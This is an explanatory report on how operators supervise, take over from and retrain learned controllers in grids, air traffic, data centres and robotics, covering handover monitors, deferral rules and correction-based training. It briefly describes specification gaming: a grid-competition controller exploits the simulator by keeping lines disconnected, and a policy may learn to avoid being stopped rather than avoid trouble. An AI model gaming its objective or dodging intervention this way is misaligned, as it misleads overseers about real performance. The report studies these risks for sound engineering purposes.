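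AI4REALNET's own software includes a screen with a live view of the grid, a history of events, warnings and suggestions that operators can adopt. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) adds a program that tries to predict when an AI agent will fail, so that it can raise an alarm. As of February 2026, the project planned to combine these parts at RTE, the French grid operator, in April. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. It gives no results from trials with operators, so it does not show whether operators run a grid better with AI than with their present tools.

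### Two air-traffic agents sit a trainee's exam

The numbers from air traffic control are firmer, but they come from an experiment in which nobody shared control with the machine. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested two programs on exercises from the basic course at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. Neither program had a learned policy. Hawk followed rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon used an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes. In January 2025 each program controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises. Instructors watched and wrote reports, which a certified assessor used to give the final grades. The developers then revised Hawk, and NATS tested it again in August. The table shows whether each program met the assessor's standard in the four skills.

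| Program and test | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Falcon, January | Yes | No | No | No |

To check the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by the programs. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and they were about as consistent on the programs as on the trainees. Hawk's improvement is less certain. It was measured on three exercises, and if the same three were used in August, the developers had already read detailed reports on Hawk's mistakes in them.

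The safety failures are the most informative result. Aircraft in these exercises must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and the assessor commented that both programs kept them that far apart. The instructors still marked the programs down, because they teach controllers to leave aircraft on paths that would stay safe even if nobody gave another instruction. The programs sometimes relied on a prediction that the aircraft would miss each other, which could prove wrong if a pilot was slow or the wind changed. An alarm based on a fixed distance limit would not have gone off in any of these cases.

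### Retraining and approval

The developers disclose much less about how they change their controllers than about how operators can switch them off. Gamble and Gao say that Google's system improves as data accumulates, but not how often Google retrains the networks, what tests a new version has to pass or who approves it. Limits enforced by a separate system at the site still apply after an update, but within them a new version could change how the cooling behaves. Gamble and Gao do not say whether operators would hear about the change beforehand.

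In Yokkaichi, Yokogawa modified the policy after the 35-day test, using records of the policy's behaviour and ENEOS Materials' analyses. The new version went into service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, but the 2023 announcement says the same policy could remain in use after a shutdown. Both may be true if the old version still worked and the companies replaced it to gain stability, or if the announcement refers to a later shutdown. At the time of the case study, plant staff were helping to build another version and said they could return to the current one if the new one failed. Neither account says who approves a new version or what tests it must pass. Yokogawa's announcement about the Fadhili plant gives no operating limits, retraining schedule or approver.

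*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a paper by power grid researchers, assumes that the grid company keeps the learned model and its reward function on secure computers, so engineers can quickly restore or retrain the controller after an attack. Secure storage would protect the reward function from tampering, but it would not correct a mistake by the people who wrote it.

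### Safe limits and the wrong objective

A limit works when somebody knows the danger and can measure it. If servers fail above a certain temperature, operators can forbid the controller from using settings that would exceed it. The objective, the quantity the controller is designed to minimise or maximise, determines which of the remaining settings it chooses. If the objective leaves out something that matters, the controller can do harm while staying within every limit.

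Following the advice to spread cooling across more machines could save energy but lose money. In an invented example, three chillers use 500 kilowatts and five do the same job with 480. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running five saves $2 an hour. If wear costs $3 for every hour that a chiller runs, the two extra machines add $6, and the company loses $4 an hour. A controller that minimises energy alone would still choose five. Neither layer of checks would stop it, because every temperature stays within its limit, and the reported savings would look excellent. Google may account for wear in some other way, but Gamble and Gao mention only energy as the quantity to minimise.

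In AI4REALNET's 2026 grid competition, a simulated opponent disconnects power lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that uses no learning and completed 189 of 208 test scenarios. The researchers had noticed that the opponent cancels an attack if any line on its target list for that region is already out of service. Their controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever the load on the grid is low enough. The competition's rules allow this, and the researchers acknowledge that it depends on how the simulation works. On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not prevent a storm, so the grid would lose the use of that line without gaining any protection. A learned controller could arrive at the same trick because it raises the score, and its developers might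 not notice.

People can forbid such a trick once they know about it, but it then becomes one more known danger. Tight limits help indirectly by restricting how far a bad objective can push the equipment. Google's narrow operating range provides this protection, which will weaken if the company widens the range as planned.

The other remedy is a better objective. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the ENEOS algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. The Yokkaichi controller learned its policy from its reward function, so changing the reward means retraining the controller. With a controller like Google's, engineers could change what the software minimises without retraining, as long as its networks already predict the quantities involved.

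Grid planners avoid relying on a single measure. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) uses four objectives for next-day planning: the heaviest line load after the loss of any one component, how far the topology departs from normal, the number of switching actions and the time spent away from the normal topology. An operator choosing among several plans can still reject one for a reason that the objectives don't cover, such as a switch that has been sticking all week. When a learned controller acts directly, nobody reviews each action in this way, and a bad objective may go unnoticed until equipment needs repair.

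## Deciding when control passes between machine and operator

Any system that lets a person take over needs a way to decide when that should happen. The operators in Yokkaichi decided by phoning a colleague. The operator can also watch and step in, the machine can ask for help, or a separate monitor, a program that checks the machine's behaviour, can raise an alarm.

### What each trigger needs and what it misses

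If the operator decides when control passes, they have to watch all the time and know the machine well enough to recognise trouble early. They can miss a failure by looking away or by mistaking a bad move for an unfamiliar good one. They also spend hours watching a machine that is working properly. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls this arrangement "human-gated" and argues that it cannot work well when a few people supervise many robots.

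If the machine is responsible for requesting help, the operator can do other work until then, but the machine needs a reliable estimate of its own chance of failing. Like the warehouse robots, it sends no request when it is wrong but estimates that chance as low, and it wastes the operator's attention when it requests help with a case it would have handled correctly.

A model's estimates of its own reliability can be very poor. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) used six vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, to diagnose the failures of a simulated robot. The models' stated confidence bore almost no relation to whether they were right. Their use of the option "cannot be determined" was no better a guide. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type where the option's position was varied, moving it from the bottom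 of the list to the top cut its use from 78–100% of cases to 0–6%.

The six models had trouble partly because they lacked force readings. When an object slipped from the gripper, a program trained on those readings could identify the cause 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best program trained on camera images. Once the models received the force readings as text, four of them did better than always guessing the most common cause. So a robot should check its own sensors before it interrupts a person.

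A separate monitor needs a standard of normal behaviour and a threshold for departures from it. It can catch mistakes the policy makes confidently, because it doesn't rely on the policy's confidence. But it misses failures that look normal, and it wastes the operator's attention on behaviour that is unusual but harmless. The simplest monitors use fixed rules. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) included one in a test of robots exploring tunnels. It raised an alarm if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new ground for 10 seconds. It would miss a robot that drove steadily down the wrong tunnel.

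### The cost rule

A single rule can govern all three triggers. Control should pass to the operator when:

expected cost if the machine continues > expected cost if the operator acts + cost of the interruption

The rule should include the expected loss from handing control to the operator because operators also make mistakes, as the remote agent in Austin did. Interrupting them also takes time and attention, and sometimes delays the task.

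Pathak and Krishna give a worked example in which a robot has just failed and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. They measure costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in total because the robot has to undo it and start over, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

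acting = 11 − 10p

asking = 6 − 1.5p

A robot should ask its operator when asking has a lower expected penalty than acting. If the robot is right 40% of the time, the expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80% the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even point is about 59%. It rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is only 1, and if that penalty is 10, the robot should never ask. The models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not follow this rule, and asked about as often when the penalty for a question was four times as large. The person in these tests was a script with fixed odds, so the numbers illustrate the rule and do not measure real operators. Pathak and Krishna's advice to base the decision on the machine's measured accuracy and ignore the confidence it reports is still sensible.

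Machine-learning researchers study the same choice under the name learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. A classifier answers the case, and a rejector decides whether to pass it to an expert instead. If all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert costs c, the best rejector defers when:

P(machine wrong) > P(expert wrong) + c

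Suppose the machine has a 12% chance of being wrong, the expert has a 5% chance, and consulting the expert carries a penalty c, on a scale where an error counts as 1. The machine should defer if c is 0.04 but keep the case if c is 0.10. The idea grew out of work from 1970 on classifiers that could decline a case for a fixed penalty, regardless of who handled it afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag also account for the expert's strengths and weaknesses. Training the classifier together with the rule for deferring lets a simple classifier concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong and leave the expert those it cannot learn.

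The consequences of relying on the machine or the operator vary from case to case, so *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the machine and the expert separate penalties that can depend on the case. The consequences also vary with the operator's state. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for deferring depend on how many cases are already waiting, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the expert's accuracy change as work accumulates. An operator with nine robots in the queue is a worse person to ask than the same operator an hour earlier, even if the tenth robot has the same problem.

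In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot practising a task can respond to a failure by trying again or by asking a person to reset the scene, which takes 8.8 seconds. Each success is valued at 50 seconds of robot time. If a second of the person's time is worth the same as a second of the robot's, a reset has to raise the chance of success by at least 17.6 percentage points (8.8 ÷ 50) to be worthwhile. If the person's time is worth five times as much, the reset has to raise the chance by at least 88 points, so the robot should almost never ask.

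Jiang and colleagues' software learns from past interventions when human help is useful. It estimates how well the robot would do alone and how much a person would improve the result. Even when the robot is doing badly, it doesn't ask for help if help has seldom improved the result in similar situations. They report that this produced fewer unnecessary alerts than the fixed rules and gave novices better support.

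### Novelty, risk and a budget for interruptions

ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues, lets a robot apply such a rule without knowing the exact costs. The robot asks for help when either of two scores is too high.

Novelty measures whether the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. The software trains several versions of the policy on different samples of the demonstrations and checks how much their proposed actions differ. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the robot's chance of finishing the task. The robot needs both scores because familiar situations can also be risky. In one test, the robot had to thread a ring over a peg. Every demonstration included that step, so it was not novel, but the robot often got stuck there. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. When either score was removed, it succeeded in 49.

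The operator sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold at the level that 1% of earlier states exceeded. This is convenient, but it bases the number of requests on how busy the operator wants to be, not on how dangerous the situation is. If 5% of states need help, a 1% budget leaves most of them without it. The budget is also approximate. In the simulated test, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, together nearly double the target.

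Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the operator as B = C × (L + I), where C is the number of switches, L is the time lost in each switch and I is the number of actions the operator takes per intervention. If each switch takes 10 steps, twenty interventions of 5 actions each give a burden of 300, while five interventions of 20 actions give 150, although the operator performs 100 actions in both cases. ThriftyDAgger therefore makes it harder to return control than to request help. The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the operator's and its risk is below the median of earlier states. The gap between the thresholds for requesting help and returning control keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

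In one study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. Under three of the methods tested, the robots requested help, and participants played a card-matching game between requests. With two of these, the older SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, a robot requests help when its action is predicted to differ from the person's. With HG-DAgger, participants watched the robots constantly and decided for themselves when to take over.

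| Method | Who triggers | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Operator | 10.6 | 5.1 | Not played |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The robots' work went worse when people answered SafeDAgger's frequent requests than when they watched the robots constantly. The study is small, and the researchers told participants to answer every request, whereas operators at work can stop answering.

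### Why most alarms can be false

When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 short segments of a robot's work ends in failure, and a monitor catches 95% of failures but raises a false alarm in 5% of normal segments. In 100,000 segments, it would catch 95 of the 100 failures and raise 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 normal segments. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, would be real.

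In general, if f is the failure rate, d the share of failures detected and a the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = fd ÷ (fd + (1 − f)a)

The table keeps d at 95%.

| Failure rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real | Alarms per real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 16% | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.9% | 54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.19% | 527 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 2 |

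Catching every failure would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.9% to 2.0%. To make about half of the alarms real, the developers would have to cut false alarms fiftyfold. If retraining makes failures ten times rarer and the monitor stays the same, each alarm becomes about ten times less likely to be real.

An operator facing these odds will see 100 false alarms in a row about 15% of the time. Jiang and colleagues warn that too many requests can cause alert fatigue, but even an alert operator can have good reason to ignore alarms. If checking an alarm takes 10 seconds and an undetected failure takes five minutes to clean up, each check saves an average of only 5.6 seconds of cleanup, so the operator should ignore the alarm to save time. If a failure could injure someone, the operator should answer every alarm, but the habit of dismissing alarms for minor failures may be hard to break.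 If a monitor detects 95% of failures and the operator answers half of the alarms at random, together they catch fewer than 48% of failures.

A monitor that does well in a published test can still give mostly false alarms where failures are rare. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a simulated robot had gone off course. It detected 86% of the bad frames and wrongly flagged 13% of the good ones. Because 64% of the test frames were bad, 92% of its alarms were correct. If only 1 frame in 1,000 were bad, the same error rates would make only about 1 alarm in 150 correct. Frames from ordinary operation might be easier to judge, since all the good frames in the test came from runs that later went wrong, but the monitor would still have to be far more accurate to be useful in a reliable fleet.

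### How AutoIntervene takes control and gives it back

One way to reduce false alarms is to require more evidence before switching control. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, August 2026) does this for a pair of robot arms that fold towels and pack boxes.

1. The policy receives images from three cameras and proposes its next 100 movements, which the arms carry out at 30 a second.
2. Five times a second, a monitor compares the current images and the first 40 proposed movements with a memory of the runs used in training. It searches only around the current stage of the task and slightly ahead, because a towel can look much the same at two stages that need different movements.
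3. The monitor calculates two scores. Visual support is the similarity between the present scene and the remembered ones, judged by the camera with the worst match. Action risk is the difference between the proposed movements and the remembered ones, judged by the arm with the worse match.
4. Six successful demonstrations, kept out of training, supply the thresholds. The monitor rejects a proposal if its visual support would fall in the lowest 5% of those demonstrations or its action risk in the highest 5%. Two rejections in a row give control to the operator, who steers by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies. These arms mirror the robot while the policy is in charge, so they are already in position.
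5. While the operator works, the policy keeps proposing movements that the robot does not carry out. The monitor checks them 30 times a second, now against the whole memory, because the operator may have moved the task to a different stage. It accepts a proposal only if it falls outside the worst 30% on both scores. Two acceptances in a row return control to the policy.

The return needs both scores because the scene can look right before the policy has a sensible plan. When Tang and Zhi removed action risk, only 56% of the returns were correct. The return is also automatic, with no step for the operator to confirm it, so the policy could resume while the operator still wants to fix something.

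Tang and Zhi tested the switching on ten runs with a box shifted by 5 centimetres, so that the robot's grasp would fail, and on ten normal runs. AutoIntervene made every switch correctly and never interrupted a normal run. Their adapted version of LazyDAgger caught 40% of the failures and interrupted eight of the normal runs. A monitor based only on novelty caught 80% but interrupted nine. AutoIntervene clearly did best, but on only one task, opening a lid. Zero false alarms in ten runs is also compatible with a true rate of about one run in four, which would be far too high for a fleet in which failures are rare.

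Tang and Zhi also compared automatic switching with an operator who chose when to take over and return control. After two rounds of retraining on the recorded takeovers, the robots completed 80.0% of attempts across seven tasks without help when switching had been automatic, against 68.6% when the operator had chosen. The operator spent an average of 123 seconds in control per task with automatic switching and 180 with manual switching. Manual switching led to a higher success rate on two tasks, each time by one run in 25. These success rates measure how much the policy learned from the takeovers, not how many failures the monitor would prevent in daily use.

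### Sharing operators among several robots

AutoIntervene checks the robot from moment to moment, whereas the monitor in *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole run so far with each demonstration and raises an alarm if even the closest one is too different. The robot's request for help then joins a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest request. This lets a few people serve several robots without watching them, but a robot about to drop something has to wait if one that is merely stuck is ahead of it.

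A request for help sometimes comes too late for the operator to fix the problem by moving the arm, such as when the robot has already tipped over a cup of marbles. In these cases, ARMADA moves the robot back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, and the operator continues from there.

Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier system in which a person watches the robot full time. Over two rounds of retraining, the share of work needing human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA began with a higher rate because moving the robot back requires extra human work, so it had more room to improve, and the larger fall does not by itself show that it ended with fewer interventions. But the intervention rate leaves out the time people spend watching, which is the main thing ARMADA saves.

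Yu and colleagues report that the monitor averaged nearly 95% accuracy over four tasks, on a measure that gives equal weight to catching failures and leaving successes alone. In a separate comparison on hanging a mug, however, it caught 78% of failures and raised false alarms in about 18% of successful runs. It can flag a slow attempt as a failure. It also reacts only after the robot has gone off course, sometimes with a noticeable delay, which leaves the operator less time to act.

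### How long a person needs to take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars that drive themselves but expect the driver to take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, finds that average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

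These figures make drivers look more uniform than they are. In *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), the range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds covers 519 averages, each for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. Individuals can be slower. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. Designers who allow only for the average driver give slower ones too little time. At 65 mph, a car travels about 260 feet in 2.72 seconds and nearly half a mile in 25.7.

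A person can also take control before understanding the situation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because drivers also differ in how well they have grasped the situation. A remote operator probably starts out knowing less than a driver, who at least knows which car needs help and where it is going.

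A late request for the driver to take over can be worse than no request, because the car may stop acting before the driver is ready. In an invented example, a car detects a hazard four seconds ahead. If it brakes by itself, it avoids a collision 70% of the time. If it hands over instead, 60% of drivers are ready in time and 90% of those avoid the collision, for an overall success rate of only 54%. With ten seconds' warning, 95% of drivers might be ready, and the success rate would rise to about 86%.

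RoboRecover includes a small test of when people should take over from a robot arm that has already gone off course. In 50 simulated scenarios, 82% of tasks succeeded when a person took control at once, and 88% succeeded when the policy carried on until a monitor raised an alarm and the person then took over. The difference is only three scenarios, which is weak evidence for waiting. The policy may also have solved some of the problems itself before any alarm, since it could recover alone in 64% of the benchmark's full set of 200 test scenarios. Li and colleagues had already removed scenarios that were nearly impossible to recover from, and they call the result exploratory. The test also didn't measure how long a distracted operator would need to understand the scene.

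Another of their results suggests that delay does make recovery harder, at least for the policy. Moving the robot back 30 steps, to a point before the error had fully developed, raised its success rate from 64% to 74%. A car on a road can't go back as a simulator can, so it has to request help earlier or, like Waymo's cars, keep control and continue towards a safe stop while it waits for an answer.

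## How an operator's corrections retrain a machine

When an operator takes over from a machine, the recording shows what the machine did, when the operator stepped in and what the operator did next. Developers can retrain the policy on this recording, but they first have to decide whether the operator showed the right way to do the task or only signalled that something was going wrong. The main retraining methods differ on this point, and they were developed in response to an older problem with plain imitation.

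### Why copying demonstrations fails

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy solely on demonstrations, which cover only the situations a competent person gets into. Each small error can take the policy into a situation for which it has fewer examples, making another error more likely. A robot arm trained on tidy picks may push a bag against the wall of a tote and have no example of how to get it out.

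In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by copying a planner that played almost perfectly. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the program had no examples of what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. More demonstrations of the same kind did not help.

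They also state a limit on how badly a copied policy can do:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π* is the expert's policy, π is the learned policy and T is the number of steps in the task. J is the expected total penalty for a run, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step. The error rate ε is the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits.

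Suppose the policy errs on one step in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) and the task takes 100 steps. The chance of at least one error is about 10%, and one error can spoil up to 100 steps, so errors can spoil up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 steps on average. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this to 40. The formula gives a worst case, and a policy that recovers easily does far better. In one prediction problem that Ross and colleagues cite, however, these values lead to about 4.7 mistakes per 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if the error rate is simply multiplied by the number of steps.

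### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to let the policy get into trouble and then ask the expert what to do there. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task itself and reaches situations that the expert never showed.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
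4. Developers add these labels to all the earlier examples and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a weak policy doesn't fill the collection with situations a better one would never reach.

With enough rounds, DAgger produces a policy for which:

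J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles the rest of the task. The error rate ε is now that of the best policy training could have found for the situations that the learned policies reach, measured on those situations. The constant does not grow with T.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 again, the middle term is 0.1 if the expert can recover from a wrong action with a loss of 1, and 0.5 if the loss is 5. If one wrong action ruins the whole run, u is 100 and the term is 10, no better than plain imitation. DAgger therefore helps much more with a jammed bag than with a dropped bottle. The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because a policy that has to handle the awkward situations it gets itself into has more to learn, and may have a higher error rate, than one tested only on the expert's situations.

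In practice the gain can be large. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a floating track in the game Super Tux Kart. Policies trained to copy the person's laps kept falling off, no matter how many laps they trained on. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the policy stopped falling off.

### Letting the operator choose when to take over

In DAgger, people have the unnatural task of naming the right steering angle for a car they are not steering, so they never feel the result. If control switches at random between person and policy, the car seems to respond late and the person may overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the operator decide when to switch. The policy drives until the operator judges the situation unsafe. The operator then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control by pressing a button. Only the operator's actions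 during the takeover go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave around parked cars. All the policies were first trained on 10,000 examples of human driving, and the DAgger and HG-DAgger policies then received up to 2,000 corrections in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy trained only by imitation left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's stayed on the road and had no collisions. They warn that there was too little road data for firm conclusions, but HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

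Kelly and colleagues also used the timing of the takeovers to set a danger threshold. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much these disagreed whenever the operator stepped in. They set the threshold at the average disagreement over the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. Operators' takeovers can therefore help set the threshold for an automatic monitor, but Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where people cannot spot danger quickly.

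### Four readings of one takeover

Suppose a warehouse arm needs 100 steps to move a bag from a tote to a box. The policy controls steps 1 to 60 but ends up pushing the bag against the wall of the tote. The operator takes over at step 61, grips the bag again and returns control after step 80. The policy then finishes the job. The table shows how four methods would treat this recording.

| Steps | HG-DAgger | Sirius | RLIF | HIL-SERL |
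|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–45, policy | Not stored | Weight 0.77 | Reward 0 | One store |
| 46–60, policy | Not stored | Weight 0 | Reward 0, but −1 at step 60 | One store |
| 61–80, operator | Copied as correct | Weight 2.5 | Reward 0 | Both stores |
| 81–100, policy | Not stored | Weight 0.77 | Reward 0 | One store, with reward 1 for success |

HG-DAgger treats the operator's correction as the right action. It keeps only the operator's 20 steps and trains the policy to imitate them. The arm learns how to free a jammed bag but not how to avoid jamming one, because the steps that caused the jam are not in the data. If the operator's grip was clumsy, the arm will copy that too.

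Sirius, the system that ARMADA's developers used for comparison, keeps the whole run but gives operators' corrections extra weight in training. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Sirius, assigns half of the total training weight to these corrections. It gives no weight to the 15 steps before a takeover, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot made about 15 movements in that time.

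Each step's weight is its group's target share of the dataset divided by the group's actual share. If the whole dataset had the same proportions as this run, the operator's steps would make up 20% of it, and each would get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The policy's other 65 steps would each get 0.5 ÷ 0.65 = 0.77. Initial demonstrations, which this example leaves out, keep their actual share. Sirius learns by imitation, so a weight of zero stops the arm from copying the bad steps but does not teach it to avoid them.

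On four assembly and packing tasks, Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. The policy performed best when corrections were given half of the weight. Keeping only the 500 runs with the most interventions worked at least as well as keeping all of the runs, which numbered more than 3,000 in one task. Each task had only one operator, so the two-second window may not suit other operators.

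*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses only the operator's decision to step in as the training signal. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, with no reward for completing the task. The motivating example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake late, when it should have avoided the situation.

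Reinforcement learning then estimates how much penalty each action leads to later. If the penalty shrinks by 1% for each step between the action and the takeover, an action that reliably leads to a takeover ten steps later has an estimated value of about −0.90. Over many runs, the policy shifts towards actions that are less likely to lead to a takeover, though it may be learning only to avoid being stopped rather than to avoid trouble. The operator's 20 steps stay in the data as experience, but the method does not assume that they were right.

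This can produce a policy much better than its teacher. In a simulated hopping task, Luo and colleagues used an artificial expert that scored about 15 on a scale where 100 is the reference score for expert performance. RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger reached 25. On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in about 20 minutes, and then succeeded every time.

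The artificial experts had an unusual advantage, though, because they decided when to step in by using a separate estimate of how well the robot was doing, which could be far better than their own control. When the weakest expert in a pen-turning task stepped in at random instead, RLIF's score fell from 64 to 28, about the same as HG-DAgger's. Luo and colleagues' mathematical bounds also give RLIF an advantage only if people judge better than they act. With DAgger, the limit on how far the policy falls short of the ideal depends on how far the operator's own actions fall short. With RLIF, it depends on either those actions or the standard by which the operator judges the robot, whichever is better. If an operator's own control would lose 30 points and their standard only 5, the main term of the limit is 30 for DAgger and 5 for RLIF.

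**Reinforcement learning uses the correction as experience.** HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also rewards success at the task itself. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), whose system builds on HIL-SERL, the method keeps two stores of data. All 100 steps go into the store of the robot's experience, with a reward at the end if the bag reaches the box. The operator's 20 steps also go into the store of demonstrations, and training draws on both stores.

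The operator's actions therefore count for more in training, but the policy becomes more likely to choose them only if they lead to success. If the robot finds a quicker way to free the bag, it can stop using the operator's method. However, HIL-SERL needs a reliable signal of success, which RLIF and the imitation methods don't need.

### When people step in and how well they correct

HG-DAgger assumes that operators make good corrections, and RLIF assumes that they step in when the robot's action is poor. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked both assumptions against recordings of real people.

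Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while HIL-SERL trained it. They watched two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the gripper in three dimensions. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. Teegavarapu and colleagues also trained a reference policy for each task and an estimate of how close any situation was to success, which let them score the actions of both the robot and the person.

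People tended to take over after a stretch in which the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had lost ground. The robot's action at the moment of takeover was on average hardly any worse than at other times, so people were apparently willing to overlook a poor action as long as the robot was making progress.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model of the operator that uses the past nine steps. On recordings not used to fit it, the model did better than one based on the quality of the latest action, but neither was accurate.

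| Model of the operator | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the latest action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the average human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

More than 80% of the better model's predictions were wrong, so most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment remains unexplained. Participants were supposed to intervene when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told this beforehand, the finding partly reflects their instructions.

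The corrections were often poor. The study scored each action by dividing the number of steps needed to finish after it by the number needed after the best available action. If the best action would finish the task in 10 steps and the operator's in 15, the score is 1.5. Corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant and task.

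These scores probably exaggerate how clumsy people are. A single small movement can rarely triple the length of a long task, so the average may come largely from situations close to the goal, where a few wasted steps make a large ratio. The scores also rely on a learned estimate of success, which can be wrong. And an operator has to start from whatever mess the robot has made, whereas someone giving a demonstration starts from a tidy scene.

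People's corrections also differed from what the robot eventually learned to do. A person might grasp an object from the left while the policy was learning to grasp it from the right. Either grasp can work, but copying the person halfway through training could keep the policy from settling on either.

### Learning from imperfect corrections with two critics

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, uses corrections as suggestions for what to try. It adds a small bonus to each step the operator controls, which encourages the policy to explore similar actions. The bonus matters less as takeovers make up a smaller share of the data, and the task reward then determines which actions the policy keeps.

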